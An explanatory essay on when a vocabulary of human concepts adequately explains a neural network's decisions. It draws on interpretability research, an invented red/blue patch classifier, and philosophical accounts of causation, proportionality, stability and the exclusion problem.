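# When a vocabulary of concepts is adequate to explain a neural network's decision

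## What does it mean to explain a network's decision in concepts?

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's output in terms of properties that people recognise, such as a colour, a shape or the presence of a beak. Such explanations are part of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that studies why machine-learning systems produce their outputs. Many methods in the field score the raw pieces of an input. For an image classifier, they produce a map of the pixels that most influenced the result. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the turn to concepts to the limits of such maps, which show where the influential pixels are but not which property of the image mattered. If the map highlights a bird's head, the classifier may have relied on the beak's shape, its colour or something else.

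The network is a long calculation. An image enters as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. The first layer computes many weighted sums of these numbers, using adjustable weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The next layer does the same with the results, and so on to the output, which for a classifier is usually a score for each possible class. The numbers an intermediate layer produces are its activations for that input. During training, an algorithm uses many labelled examples to adjust the weights until the outputs mostly match the labels.

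To talk about explanations, it is enough to split the network at one layer. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) represents the network as a function f from inputs to outputs. A function h computes the activations at this layer from the input x, and a function g computes the output from those activations, so f(x) = g(h(x)).

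Anyone who has the weights can write f out in full and use it to predict every output without error. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue that for a large language model this description would still be useless as an explanation of what the network does in a specific context. It would list an enormous number of arithmetic steps without showing which of them made the difference between one output and another.

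### Concepts and vocabularies

Kůr and colleagues define a concept as a function c that gives every input a value between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that the property is absent, 1 means that it is present, and values in between mean that it is present to a degree. For pictures of coloured patches, "red" is the function with value 1 on red patches and 0 on the rest. The definition can safely be extended to allow more values, so that "exact shade" is a single concept with one value for each shade.

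On this definition, a concept is a property of the input. Whether a patch is red does not depend on what happens inside the network. To find out whether the activations encode this property, researchers fit a probe, usually a small classifier, that estimates c(x) from the activations h(x). The estimate can be wrong for a particular patch, so the concept is distinct from its representation in the network.

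The definition also doesn't require that a person could apply the function. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count any distinct and reusable unit of information as a concept, and they expect networks to have some that people have no words for. An explanation meant for people has to use properties they can grasp, so "concept" will mean a property of that kind.

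A vocabulary is the set of concepts that an explanation may use. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) worked with CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "smiling" or "wearing glasses". They chose a handful of these attributes as their vocabulary and treated everything else in the picture as background. If hair colour is not in the vocabulary, no explanation will mention it, however much it affects the network's decision. Bjøru and colleagues therefore warn against choosing concepts by what ought to guide a classifier, since the explanations would then never reveal the unwanted influences.

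### What an explanation is about

Researchers can look for concepts in a trained network or build them in from the start. Poeta and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bird classifier. In post-hoc explanation, an investigator takes a finished classifier and may ask how the class "parrot" relates to beak shapes, wing colours and feather types. It is an open question whether the network uses those concepts in its calculation. Someone designing the classifier from scratch can instead require one of its layers to represent concepts explicitly. A concept bottleneck model, for example, is trained to predict named concepts first and to compute its output from those predictions. The predictions are therefore part of the calculation by design, but this does not establish what information they carry.

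An explanation can also cover a single decision or the network's behaviour in general. Bjøru and colleagues explained a classifier that sorts the CelebA faces into young and old. They used an image generator to alter a property of a face, then ran the classifier on the altered picture. Adding grey hair switched the output from "young" to "old" for one man but not for one woman. Across the 1,505 test faces that lacked grey hair and were classified as young, the probability that grey hair would switch the output was 0.318 overall, 0.580 among men and 0.181 among women. So "the output was 'young' because the hair was not grey" may be right about a particular man but a poor summary of the classifier. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that some of the switching may have occurred because the generator made worse pictures of grey hair than of other changes.

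In either case, the thing to explain is the network's output, not the true label. The pixels in a photograph cause the classifier to output "young", but they don't cause the person to be young. The output and the label can also differ. In one altered picture, Bjøru and colleagues made a young face old without adding grey hair or glasses, and the classifier still returned "young". The distinction affects the choice of vocabulary too. They picked the attributes that correlated most with the true label, which is a convenient way to search but could miss a property that affects the classifier's output and has little to do with age.

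### Prediction, dependence and level of detail

We can ask three questions about a vocabulary proposed to explain a network's decisions: can we predict the output from the concepts, does the output depend on them, and do they have the right level of detail? Discussions of concept-based explanation often conflate these questions, but a vocabulary can do well on one and badly on another.

Concepts suffice to predict a network's output on a collection of inputs if some rule gives the correct output for every input in the collection from its concept values alone. Researchers can assess this with completeness scores, which measure the share of a network's above-chance accuracy that can be recovered from concept scores alone. Whether the concepts suffice depends on which properties happen to occur together in the collection, so the result can change when the collection does.

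Dependence concerns what the output would have been if the concept had had a different value. To find out, one has to intervene by changing the concept from outside, without changing its other causes or affecting the output by another route. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) gives a simple case in which a concept predicts the output but the output does not depend on it. A network receives pictures of cats and dogs, and its output depends only on whether the animal is black or white. In the data, 90 per cent of the cats are white and 90 per cent of the dogs are black, so anyone who knows the species can predict the output nine times in ten. Yet replacing a white cat with a white dog does not change the output.

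A successful probe shows that someone can recover a concept from the activations, but the rest of the network may not use that concept, so the probe does not establish dependence either. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough apparatus might work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond makes no use of it.

Experiments on real networks show the same gap. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from activations that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations changed the answer, although probes recovered little from them. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) describes a language model that infers how expert its conversation partner is. Probes recovered the partner's expertise best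 at layer 8, but changing the relevant activations had no effect on the output until near layer 36. That experiment covered one model and 28 base conversations, so the layer numbers may not apply to other models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a model that judges statements true or false, and found that many of the features with the most weight in a probe had little influence on the model's judgement, but that a smaller set influenced both the probe and the judgement.

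Even when it is clear what an output depends on, the dependence can be described at different levels of detail. An output that depends on the colour of a patch also depends on the values of its pixels and on the activations those pixels produce, and a true explanation could cite any of these. Yeh and colleagues asked 50 people to work out what two image classifiers relied on. Each picture showed an object, such as a cab, above a caption with the object's name. One classifier used the object and the other the caption. When shown maps of the influential pixels, 52 per cent of the participants answered correctly, about as many as would by guessing, whereas almost all of them did when shown scores for the concepts. So the level of an explanation affects what people learn from it. It is harder to tell from this experiment how to find the right level, because the experimenters already knew which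 two concepts mattered and supplied them.

### A network for coloured patches

An invented network, small enough to check by hand, helps separate the three questions. It takes a picture of a single patch and outputs "stop" if the patch is red and "go" otherwise. The patches come in four equally common shades, two red (scarlet and crimson) and two blue (navy and sky), and are either octagons or circles. In data set A, every combination of shade and shape is equally common. In data set B, every red patch is an octagon and every blue patch is a circle.

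| Shade | Network's output | Shapes in data set A | Shapes in data set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| scarlet | stop | octagon, circle | octagon |
| crimson | stop | octagon, circle | octagon |
| navy | go | octagon, circle | circle |
| sky | go | octagon, circle | circle |

The data sets differ only in the patches they provide for explaining the network, which is the same in each case. The network would output "stop" for a red circle, even though data set B contains no red circles.

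The true label can also differ from the output here. Suppose the people who made the patches meant "stop" to be the label for octagons. In data set A, shape would then account for the correct answers and colour for the network's answers, so someone who looked for concepts that match the labels would explain the correct answers instead of the network's.

Five candidate vocabularies contain one concept each: the exact shade, red or not, scarlet or not, coloured or not, and octagon or not. "Red or not" is the natural choice, and each of the others seems flawed.

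The exact shade predicts every output, and the output depends on it, since repainting a scarlet patch navy changes the output. But an explanation that cites the exact shade includes unnecessary detail. Someone told that the network output "stop" because the patch was scarlet may well conclude, wrongly, that a crimson patch would have given a different result. The explanation violates what philosophers call proportionality, the requirement that a cited cause include enough detail to account for the effect and leave out any detail that makes no difference to it.

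"Scarlet or not" has a related fault, because it separates scarlet from crimson, which the network treats alike. A worse fault is that it groups crimson with the blues, even though the network treats them differently. Knowing that a patch is not scarlet is therefore not enough to predict the output. It is also unclear what the output would be if a scarlet patch were another color, since crimson would leave it at "stop" and navy would change it to "go".

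The concept "coloured or not" is too general. Every patch in both data sets is coloured, so the concept cannot distinguish a "stop" from a "go". Colour does have some effect on the network's output, because removing the colour from a red patch would change the output from "stop" to "go". But being coloured is never enough for a "stop", because the patch has to be red.

"Octagon or not" is useless for predicting the output in data set A, where half the octagons get "stop" and half get "go". In data set B it predicts every output, but it is still the wrong explanation, because changing a red octagon to a red circle would not change the output.

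This situation has occurred in real networks under controlled conditions. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures of simple objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so any one of the four was enough to predict the label. Nobody could have told from the training pictures which property a network had learned to use. They then tested the networks on pictures in which the properties varied independently. These pictures serve the same purpose as data set A does for the patch network. For each property, they measured how often the outputs matched it. All three types of network matched colour nearly 100 per cent of the time. Two of the types matched the other properties only at the chance rate of one in three, and the third matched them a little more often than that.

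Predictive success alone therefore cannot identify the right concept. On data set B, exact shade, red and octagon all predict the output without error, and more patches of the same kind will never distinguish them. Data set A rules out octagon but leaves exact shade and red tied. Breaking that tie requires an account of how much detail a cause should contain.

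## What makes a cause neither too specific nor too general?

A rule about how much detail a cause should contain depends on a definition of causation. Most of this debate uses interventionism, an account of causation associated mainly with the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. On this account, if C causes E, then changing C in the right way changes E.

### Interventions and the minimal condition

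The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives an example in which air pressure affects both the reading of a barometer and the chance of a storm. A storm is therefore more likely when we observe a low reading, so P(storm | low reading) is higher than P(storm). But pushing the needle down by hand does not change the weather. Pearl writes this intervention as do(low reading), and P(storm | do(low reading)) equals P(storm).

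Even when an experimenter deliberately changes something, we can misidentify the cause of the result. For example, patients given a drug that does nothing might recover faster because taking a drug gives them hope. Their faster recovery depends on the experimenter giving them the drug, but not on the drug itself.

Woodward and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock therefore define an intervention on X with respect to Y by four conditions. The intervention takes full control of X, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it. It can affect Y only through X, which rules out the drug trial. Its causes, too, can affect Y only through X, which rules out an experimenter who checks the air pressure before deciding where to push the needle. Finally, the intervention leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from any that lie between X and Y.

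Repainting a scarlet patch navy is an intervention on its colour only if the shape stays the same and the paint adds no texture that the network also responds to. Bjøru and colleagues worried that their image generator made worse pictures of grey hair, because the picture quality could affect the network's output separately from hair colour.

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, gives a minimal condition for causation, on which X causes Y in background circumstances B if and only if some intervention that changed X from one value to another in B would change the value of Y. "Octagon or not" fails this condition because no change of shape alters the patch network's output. All four colour concepts meet it, even "coloured or not", because removing the colour from a red patch changes the output to "go".

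The condition is easy to meet because a single such intervention is enough. Woodward also considers a stricter version, in which every intervention that changes X from x1 to x2 must produce the same change in Y, from y1 to y2. "Scarlet or not" fails this version because the result depends on which shade replaces scarlet. He doesn't think either version is clearly more correct, and he mostly uses the lenient one. But in *Downward Causation and Levels* he requires a cause to have the same effect however its value comes about, which is close to the strict version.

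On this view, to explain an output is to show how it would have been different if its causes had been different. Woodward insists that an explanation has to display this pattern, and that a theory which only implies it is not enough. Fundamental physics may imply everything that happens on the stock market, but nobody has explained a price movement until they can write down what prices depend on and how. The physicist Richard Feynman, who had helped create the theory that describes electrons, said in the 1950s that he still did not understand why superconductivity occurred. A neural network is a less clear case, since anyone who has the weights can compute the output for any altered input. But each computation gives the answer for only one input, and it would take many of them to notice that every red patch gets "stop".

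### Sophie and the scarlet target

Sophie is a pigeon. Her trainers have taught her to peck at targets of any shade of red and at no others. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. The philosopher Stephen Yablo used this case in 1992 to argue that the target's being red is a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet. (He wanted to defend the view that mental states cause actions against the objection that brain states already do all the causing.)

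In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo sets two conditions on a cause. The effect must require it, so that "nothing less would have done", and it must be enough for the effect, so that "nothing more was needed". He makes these conditions precise using the relation between a property and its more specific versions. Scarlet is a determinate of red, meaning that being scarlet is one way of being red, and red is a determinable of scarlet. He also says that one candidate cause, x, screens off another, y, from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x been present without y.

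Rubenstein's *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* defines a proportional cause as one that is enough for its effect and required by it. A cause is enough for an effect if it screens off all its determinates (more specific versions of it). The effect requires the cause if none of the cause's determinables (more general versions of it) screens it off.

The target's being red meets both conditions. If the target had been red but not scarlet, Sophie would still have pecked, so its being red was enough. If it had been coloured but not red, she would not have pecked, so its being coloured does not screen off its being red. Its being scarlet fails because its being red screens it off, and its being coloured fails because it was not enough.

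The definition can favour either a more general or a more specific cause, depending on the case. Rubenstein discusses an old example in which a bolt suddenly snaps and a bridge collapses. If the bridge could have redistributed the weight had the bolt given way gradually, "the bolt snapped" is too general, and "the bolt snapped suddenly" is the proportional cause. If the bridge would have collapsed either way, the suddenness is superfluous, and "the bolt snapped" is the proportional cause.

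Yablo thinks proportionality bears on what the cause is, but it is less clear how strictly he means this. In *Superproportionality* he writes that c causes e "only if" it meets both demands. Soon afterwards he treats this as a matter of degree, saying that the more fully a pain screens off the underlying brain state from a wince, the better a candidate the pain is to be the wince's cause. In 1992 he had written that "normally the more proportional candidate is to be preferred", which allows for exceptions. Rubenstein thinks it is a mistake to attribute to Yablo the view that every cause must be proportional to its effect. Few philosophers hold that view, though Christian List, Peter Menzies and Michael Strevens do.

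### From causes to variables

Woodward agrees that "red" is the better answer, but he thinks "scarlet" can also be true. He explains the difference using variables, because anyone who uses a variable has to specify its possible values. The variable RED has the values red and not red, and SCARLET has the values scarlet and not scarlet. Both meet the minimal condition for being a cause of pecking, since changing a scarlet target to a blue one would stop Sophie from pecking. But someone who uses only SCARLET can't express the fact that she also pecks at crimson targets.

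In *Proportionality* (2021), Woodward says a causal claim can be faulty because it implies a dependence that does not exist (falsity) or leaves out one that does (omission). He argues that the claim that Sophie pecked because the target was coloured is false, since she does not peck at targets of every colour. The claim that she pecked because it was scarlet leaves out the other shades of red. The first claim is true, however, if we take it to imply only that some change from coloured to uncoloured would stop her from pecking.

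The 2018 version of proportionality builds on this distinction. It compares claims that explain the same effect with different variables and that all meet the minimal condition. Other things being equal, Woodward holds, we should prefer those that "more fully represent or exhibit those patterns of dependence that hold". Proportionality comes in degrees and truth does not, which is one of his reasons for not making proportionality a condition of truth. So for Woodward it ranks causal claims that may all be true. Someone who says that the network output "stop" because the patch was scarlet may have named a cause correctly, but their explanation answers fewer questions about what else would have produced a "stop" than a more proportional one would.

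### Three tests for an equation

Rubenstein describes an earlier form of Woodward's proposal in terms of structural equations, which state how the value of an effect depends on the values of its causes. For example, if a platform collapses under any weight above 1,000 kilograms, the variable "more than 1,000 kg or not" yields a simple equation in which the platform collapses if the value is yes and holds if it is no.

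A cause at the right level of detail is exhaustive, meaning that it covers every relevant situation. A variable with only two values, 800 kg and 1,600 kg, would not cover a weight of 1,200 kg. The cause is also accurate, meaning that it is correct about the situations it covers. With the variable "1,600 kg or not", the equation would wrongly imply that the platform holds at 1,200 kg. Finally, the cause is parsimonious, meaning that its different values go with different values of the effect. An equation that used the exact weight would be exhaustive and accurate but not parsimonious, since it would distinguish 1,200 kg from 1,300 kg even though the platform collapses under both.

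Whether a cause is too specific or too general depends on which situations are relevant. A one-kilogram bomb would also bring the platform down, but it does not seem to count against the equation. Rubenstein notes that it is hard to say in general what makes a situation relevant. For a neural network, the corresponding problem is deciding which inputs an explanation has to cover.

### The colour concepts, one at a time

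Suppose the network has just output "stop" for a scarlet patch. The relevant situations are patches in the four shades, plus a grey patch, for which the network outputs "go". The grey patch is included so that "coloured or not" can take both values.

The variable "red or not" passes every test. The equation that gives "stop" for red and "go" otherwise is correct for all five patches, and the variable's two values correspond to different outputs. Yablo's demands give the same result here as they did for Sophie.

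With "scarlet or not", the natural equation gives "stop" for scarlet and "go" otherwise. It is exhaustive and parsimonious, but it wrongly gives "go" for crimson. In Yablo's terms, the effect did not require the cause, and in Woodward's, the explanation has the fault of omission.

"Coloured or not" is too general. Its equation is wrong about navy and sky, and the claim is false if it is read as covering all coloured patches.

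We can also make up a variable with two values, scarlet and navy. Its equation is accurate and parsimonious, because scarlet always gets "stop" and navy always gets "go", but not exhaustive, because it leaves out crimson, sky and grey. The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall used a variable of this kind, with the values scarlet and cyan, as a counterexample to Woodward's earlier definition. Under Woodward's 2018 version, the two-value variable ranks below "red or not", which captures dependences that it misses.

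The accounts differ on the exact shade. Yablo's definition applies to properties, and the exact shade of this patch is scarlet, so the exact shade is too specific under that definition. But this puts "exact shade" in the same class as "scarlet or not", although the exact shade can convey much more. If we also have a list of the shades that get "stop", we can learn from the exact shade everything we can learn from "red or not". The equation is then exhaustive and accurate, and fails only on parsimony, because it has five values for two outputs.

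By 2018 Woodward had dropped the requirement of parsimony in response to criticism. He accepts that a fine-grained colour variable, with a rule connecting its values to pecking, captures the pattern just as well as RED does. His only criticism is that it is less economical. His later version therefore allows us to choose "red or not" over "exact shade" but does not require it, just as data set A did not favour either. Rubenstein objects that this seems to remove any reason to prefer general causes. To show that "red" is the better explanation, we need either Yablo's demand that nothing less would have done or a separate argument for economy.

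The ranking also depends on what we want to explain. Suppose the network first computes a score, 0.99 for scarlet and 0.90 for crimson, and outputs "stop" whenever the score is above 0.5. "Red" is proportional to the output, but it is too general to explain the score. Woodward accepts that proportionality depends on which effect we choose, and that this choice reflects the investigator's interests.

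### Stability

A cause can have the right amount of detail and still produce its effect only in unusual conditions. Stability is how well a causal relation continues to hold when background circumstances change. *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) defines a background circumstance as any state of affairs that the values of the cause and effect variables give no explicit information about. For the claim that pressing the pedal makes a car accelerate, one such circumstance is that the pedal is properly connected to the motor.

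They discuss an imaginary gene that makes people take risks. Mary has the gene and went bungee-jumping yesterday. "The gene causes bungee-jumping" holds only for people who can afford it and live near a place that offers it. "The gene causes risk-taking" holds wherever there is some risk to take, so it is more stable and is a better explanation. Frequencies in a population may not reveal this difference. If everyone with the gene happened to live where bungee-jumping was the easiest risk to take, the two claims would fit the data equally well. Data set B likewise doesn't reveal the difference between colour and shape.

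Blanchard and colleagues argue that a causal claim can become more stable in two ways. The first is to make it broader. For example, a claim about risk-taking can be broader than one about bungee-jumping, because it holds in every circumstance in which the narrower claim holds and in others too. The second, which they call guidance, is to make a necessary circumstance explicit. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" is unstable because high levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease, whereas high levels of high-density cholesterol are mostly harmless. Specifying low-density cholesterol does not add any circumstances in which cholesterol causes heart disease, but it states the condition on which the effect depends.

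In the cholesterol case, stability and proportionality favour the same change, since "high cholesterol" is also too general to be a proportional cause. But they can favour different concepts. Suppose the patch network behaves as before in bright pictures but outputs "stop" only for scarlet in dim ones. In bright pictures, "red or not" is the proportional concept, and "scarlet or not" gives the wrong answer for crimson. However, scarlet patches get "stop" in any light, which isn't true of red patches in general. So for a scarlet patch in a bright picture, proportionality favours "red" and stability favours "scarlet".

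Neither "red" nor "scarlet" is automatically the better explanation. Someone describing how the network handles a collection of bright pictures should use "red", but someone who needs to know which patches will still get "stop" at night should use "scarlet". Adding brightness to the vocabulary resolves the conflict. The explanation becomes "bright and red, or dim and scarlet", which is accurate in both conditions but harder to grasp.

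### Conditional irrelevance and explanatory autonomy

Proportionality and stability are ways of assessing a causal claim, whereas conditional irrelevance is a relation between two sets of variables, one high-level and one low-level, with respect to an effect. Woodward defines it in terms of interventions. Both sets must be relevant to the effect when considered separately. But once an intervention has set the high-level variables, changing the low-level variables in any way compatible with those settings makes no further difference to the effect.

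Exact shade is relevant to the patch network's output. But if we hold the patch at red, the shade can change only between scarlet and crimson, which makes no difference to the output. Exact shade is therefore irrelevant conditional on "red or not". It is still relevant conditional on "scarlet or not", because a patch that is not scarlet may be crimson or navy, and these give different outputs.

One high-level state can have many low-level realisations, but we can ignore the differences between them only if they all lead to the same effect. In one of Woodward's examples, chemistry depends heavily on the forces inside an atom's nucleus, because without them there would be no stable atoms. But for most chemical purposes, a chemist who knows a few variables, such as the mass and charge of the nucleus, can ignore everything else about those forces.

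Conditional irrelevance does not guarantee proportionality. If we hold the exact shade constant, small differences between pixels don't affect the patch network's output, so "exact shade" makes the pixel values irrelevant just as "red or not" does. Yablo would still call "exact shade" too specific. The test therefore detects concepts that are too coarse but not those that are too fine. Its result can also vary between inputs. In the light-sensitive version of the network, shade is irrelevant given red in bright pictures but not in dim ones.

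When conditional irrelevance holds, Woodward calls the high-level explanation autonomous. He concedes that complete autonomy may be uncommon and allows for weaker forms, in which low-level details matter only in rare cases or outside a normal range. If the network answered "go" to one crimson patch in a million because of an odd pattern of pixels, "red" would still explain nearly all of its outputs. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, develops the idea into a general account on which autonomy can be partial, with some low-level details mattering and others not. She argues that philosophers have wrongly assumed that a science must be either fully independent of physics or only apparently so.

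For Woodward, autonomy makes a high-level explanation no worse than a low-level one that someone could actually write out, but it does not make it better. We use high-level explanations partly because of our limitations, since nobody can work with the position of every molecule in a gas, but those limitations do not determine whether an adequate high-level explanation exists. In some systems, no small set of variables makes the low-level details irrelevant, so no high-level explanation will be adequate, however useful one would be.

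## Can a concept be a cause if the neurons already do all the work?

To choose between "red" and "scarlet" as the cause of an output, we must assume that a concept can be a cause. But the activations at any one layer determine the network's output, since the later layers compute it from those activations alone. A sceptic can therefore agree that "red" is a convenient summary and still deny that it has any effect. Philosophers call this the exclusion problem. They have mostly discussed it for minds and brains, and its best-known defender is Jaegwon Kim.

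### The exclusion argument

Suppose someone with a headache reaches for an aspirin. We would normally say that the headache made them do it. But neurons in their brain also fired, and the firing seems enough to account for the movement. Kroedel, in *The Exclusion Problem*, sets out the difficulty as five claims, each of them plausible, that conflict with one another:

1. Distinctness: mental events are distinct from physical events.
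2. Efficacy: some mental events have physical effects.
3. Completeness: every physical event that has a cause has a physical cause.
4. Exclusion: an effect can have two causes at the same moment only if they overdetermine it.
5. No overdetermination: the effects of mental events are not systematically overdetermined.

Two causes overdetermine an effect when either would have produced it without the other, as when two members of a firing squad both hit their victim.

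The headache causes the hand to move (efficacy). The movement also has a physical cause (completeness), which is not the headache (distinctness). Because it has two causes, the movement is overdetermined (exclusion). The same reasoning applies to everything anyone does for a mental reason, so the overdetermination is systematic, which contradicts the last claim. Kim argues that anyone who accepts distinctness has to deny that mental events have physical effects, and he takes this as a reason to reject distinctness.

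The main reason to think mental states are distinct from physical states is that very different physical states can underlie the same mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives the example of pain, which humans, cats and perhaps octopuses feel despite having very different nervous systems. The physical state that underlies a pain on a particular occasion is its realiser. An older version of the entry notes that the argument against mental causation threatens any property with many possible realisers, including those studied in biology and geology. It therefore applies to a neural network whether or not the network has a mind.

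Suppose that one layer of the patch network has only two activations, and that the network outputs "stop" if they add up to more than 1. The sum exceeds 1 for both shades of red and for neither shade of blue, so we can say that the network represents a patch as red when the sum exceeds 1. A scarlet patch produces the activations 0.9 and 0.6. The five claims become:

1. Distinctness: representing the patch as red is not the same as having the activations 0.9 and 0.6, because a crimson patch produces 0.5 and 0.7.
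2. Efficacy: representing the patch as red causes the output "stop".
3. Completeness: the activations 0.9 and 0.6 cause the output "stop".
4. Exclusion: the output does not have two causes at the same layer, unless it is overdetermined.
5. No overdetermination: the network's outputs are not systematically overdetermined.

### Which claim to give up

Some philosophers deny that mental states cause anything. The biologist Thomas Huxley, whom Yablo quotes, thought that the feeling of willing an act was only a symbol of the brain state that caused the act. Applied to a neural network, this view implies that "red" is a label people attach to certain activations and has no effect on the output.

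Robb (2013), in *The Identity Theory as a Solution to the Exclusion Problem*, gives up distinctness by holding that every mental property is a physical property. We could likewise say that representing a patch as red is just having activations that sum to more than 1, so the representation is nothing over and above the activations. But having a sum above 1 is still a different property from having the activations 0.9 and 0.6, and we can ask which property caused the "stop".

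A few philosophers doubt completeness, for instance because quantum physics might leave gaps in the physical causes of what we do. A network has no such gaps, as anyone can confirm by doing the arithmetic. But the arithmetic shows only that the activations are sufficient for the output, and completeness also requires that they cause it. According to some replies, they are sufficient for the output but don't cause it. One such reply is that the two levels have different effects, with a brain state causing the exact movement of someone's arm and a belief causing the movement to be the hailing of a cab. Similarly, the exact activations might cause the exact sum that the network computes, while representing red causes the "stop".

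Kroedel argues that we can give up exclusion. Suppose a defendant goes to prison only if two jurors agree, and both vote to convict. Both votes cause the imprisonment, but they do not overdetermine it, because neither would have been enough without the other. Kroedel argues that a headache and its realiser can be like the two votes. If the headache had occurred without its usual realiser, some other tissue would have had to realise it, perhaps implanted fibres, and these might have lacked the connections that move the hand. The hand might then have stayed still, so this is not a case of overdetermination either. If that argument fails, Kroedel would give up the last claim instead, because a state and its realiser are very unlike two members of a firing squad.

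### Causes as difference-makers

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, complain that philosophers have argued about exclusion without first settling what a cause is. They take a cause to be something that makes a difference to its effect. F makes a difference to G if it meets two conditions:

- Presence: if F were present, G would be present.
- Absence: if F were absent, G would be absent.

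We apply the conditions by considering the situations most similar to the actual one. Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking 150 mg. "At least 150 mg" meets both conditions. "More than 50 mg" fails the presence condition, because 100 mg would not have worked. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the absence condition, because 200 mg would have worked too.

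The presence condition requires a change to the standard theory of such conditionals, due to the philosopher David Lewis. In that theory, no other situation is as close to the actual one as the actual one itself. The presence condition would then be true whenever F and G both occurred, so it could never exclude a cause that is too general. List and Menzies therefore allow other situations to count as equally close.

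In their main example, researchers at Caltech recorded neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys and used the firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5 per cent accuracy. Many different sequences of firing have the same average rate, so many sequences can realise the same intention. If the exact sequence had not occurred, another sequence realising the same intention would have, and the monkey would have reached for the same target. The intention therefore meets both conditions, but the exact sequence fails the absence condition.

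This refutes Kim's principle as List and Menzies first state it, that if a physical state is sufficient for an effect, nothing the state realises can cause that effect. They then consider a fairer version, that a state and its realiser never both make a difference to the same effect, and prove that it holds in some systems but not in others.

To prove this, suppose an intention M makes a difference to a movement B, and a neural state N realises M. N meets the presence condition because the closest situations with N are among the closest situations with M, and B occurs in all of those. To meet the absence condition as well, B must not occur in the closest situations without N. In those situations, either M is absent too, and B does not occur, or another state realises M. So N makes a difference to B if and only if B would not occur in the closest situations where another state realises M.

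If B would not occur in any of those situations, List and Menzies call the relation between M and B realisation-sensitive, and M and N are both causes. If B would still occur in at least some of them, the relation is realisation-insensitive, and the high-level property M is a cause but its realiser N is not. This is the reverse of what Kim's argument led us to expect. But if B does not occur in some of the closest situations with M, M fails the presence condition, and a realiser may be the cause instead.

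We can see both kinds of displacement by comparing the patch network with a stricter one, which computes the same activations but outputs "stop" only if they add up to more than 1.4.

| Shade | Activations | Sum | Patch network | Stricter network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scarlet | 0.9, 0.6 | 1.5 | stop | stop |
| crimson | 0.5, 0.7 | 1.2 | stop | go |
| navy | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3 | go | go |
| sky | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.5 | go | go |

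Suppose each network has just output "stop" for a scarlet patch, and we replace its activations for scarlet with its activations for crimson. The patch network still outputs "stop", so the exact activations fail the absence condition, and representing red is the cause.

In the stricter network, the same replacement changes the output to "go", so representing red fails the presence condition. The exact activations meet both conditions as long as the four pairs in the table are the only possibilities. If we also consider slightly different activations, such as 0.91 and 0.6, the exact activations fail the absence condition. The cause is then a sum above 1.4, which only scarlet patches produce. The narrower concept "scarlet" therefore replaces "red", and we still don't need to cite exact activations.

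Kim answers that causation is production, a stronger relation than dependence. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained clearly what production is. If it only means being sufficient for an effect, then a man who takes a contraceptive pill thereby causes himself not to become pregnant. The example shows that sufficiency is not causation, but it does not show that production doesn't exist. A defender of Kim can still say that "stop" depends on "red" only because "red" depends on the activations that produce "stop". The high-level property then looks like a "freeloader", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry puts it.

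### Does the account find the right causes?

In *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, McDonnell (2017) objects that the account makes too many ordinary causal claims false. We say that drinking hemlock killed Socrates, that a thrown rock broke a window and that a dog's bark woke a baby. But another poison would have killed Socrates, a brick would have broken the window and a slammed door would have woken the baby. If the absence condition fails in these cases, hemlock did not cause Socrates' death on this account.

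List and Menzies could answer that the condition fails only if another poison would have replaced the hemlock. McDonnell points out that they made a similar assumption about the pigeon, that another shade of red would have replaced the actual one. The original story doesn't specify what would have replaced that shade.

In McDonnell's other case, a child named Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window. If she had not thrown it, another child, Billy, would have, and the window would still have broken. Nearly everyone agrees that Suzy's throw was the cause, but it fails the absence condition. On this account, the cause would instead be "a child's throw". A neural network with a backup unit that is active only when the main unit is silent would raise the same difficulty, because removing the main unit would leave the output unchanged.

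McDonnell concludes, in agreement with Woodward, that proportionality makes an explanation better but that a cause does not have to be proportional to its effect. This preserves the ordinary causal claims, but proportionality then cannot answer the exclusion argument, which is about causes rather than explanations.

Jäger (2021) argues in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* that the account also accepts causes it should reject. Scientists put a crimson disk and a blue disk in a box, draw the crimson one at random and show it to the pigeon, who pecks. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and she would not have pecked. Being crimson therefore meets both conditions, although the exact shade is still superfluous. Similarly, if the only patches available were scarlet and navy, the patch network's exact activations would become a cause of "stop", even though the network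 had not changed.

Jäger also objects that List and Menzies never explain how many situations count as closest. In the stricter network, representing red fails the presence condition only if a crimson patch is among the closest red ones. If we count only scarlet patches as close, red and scarlet are both causes. Ordinary speech gives us no reason to include near misses. Suppose Anna bets that the light would come on if she flicked the switch. If she then flicks it and the light comes on, she wins, even if the fuse was unreliable and the light could easily have stayed off.

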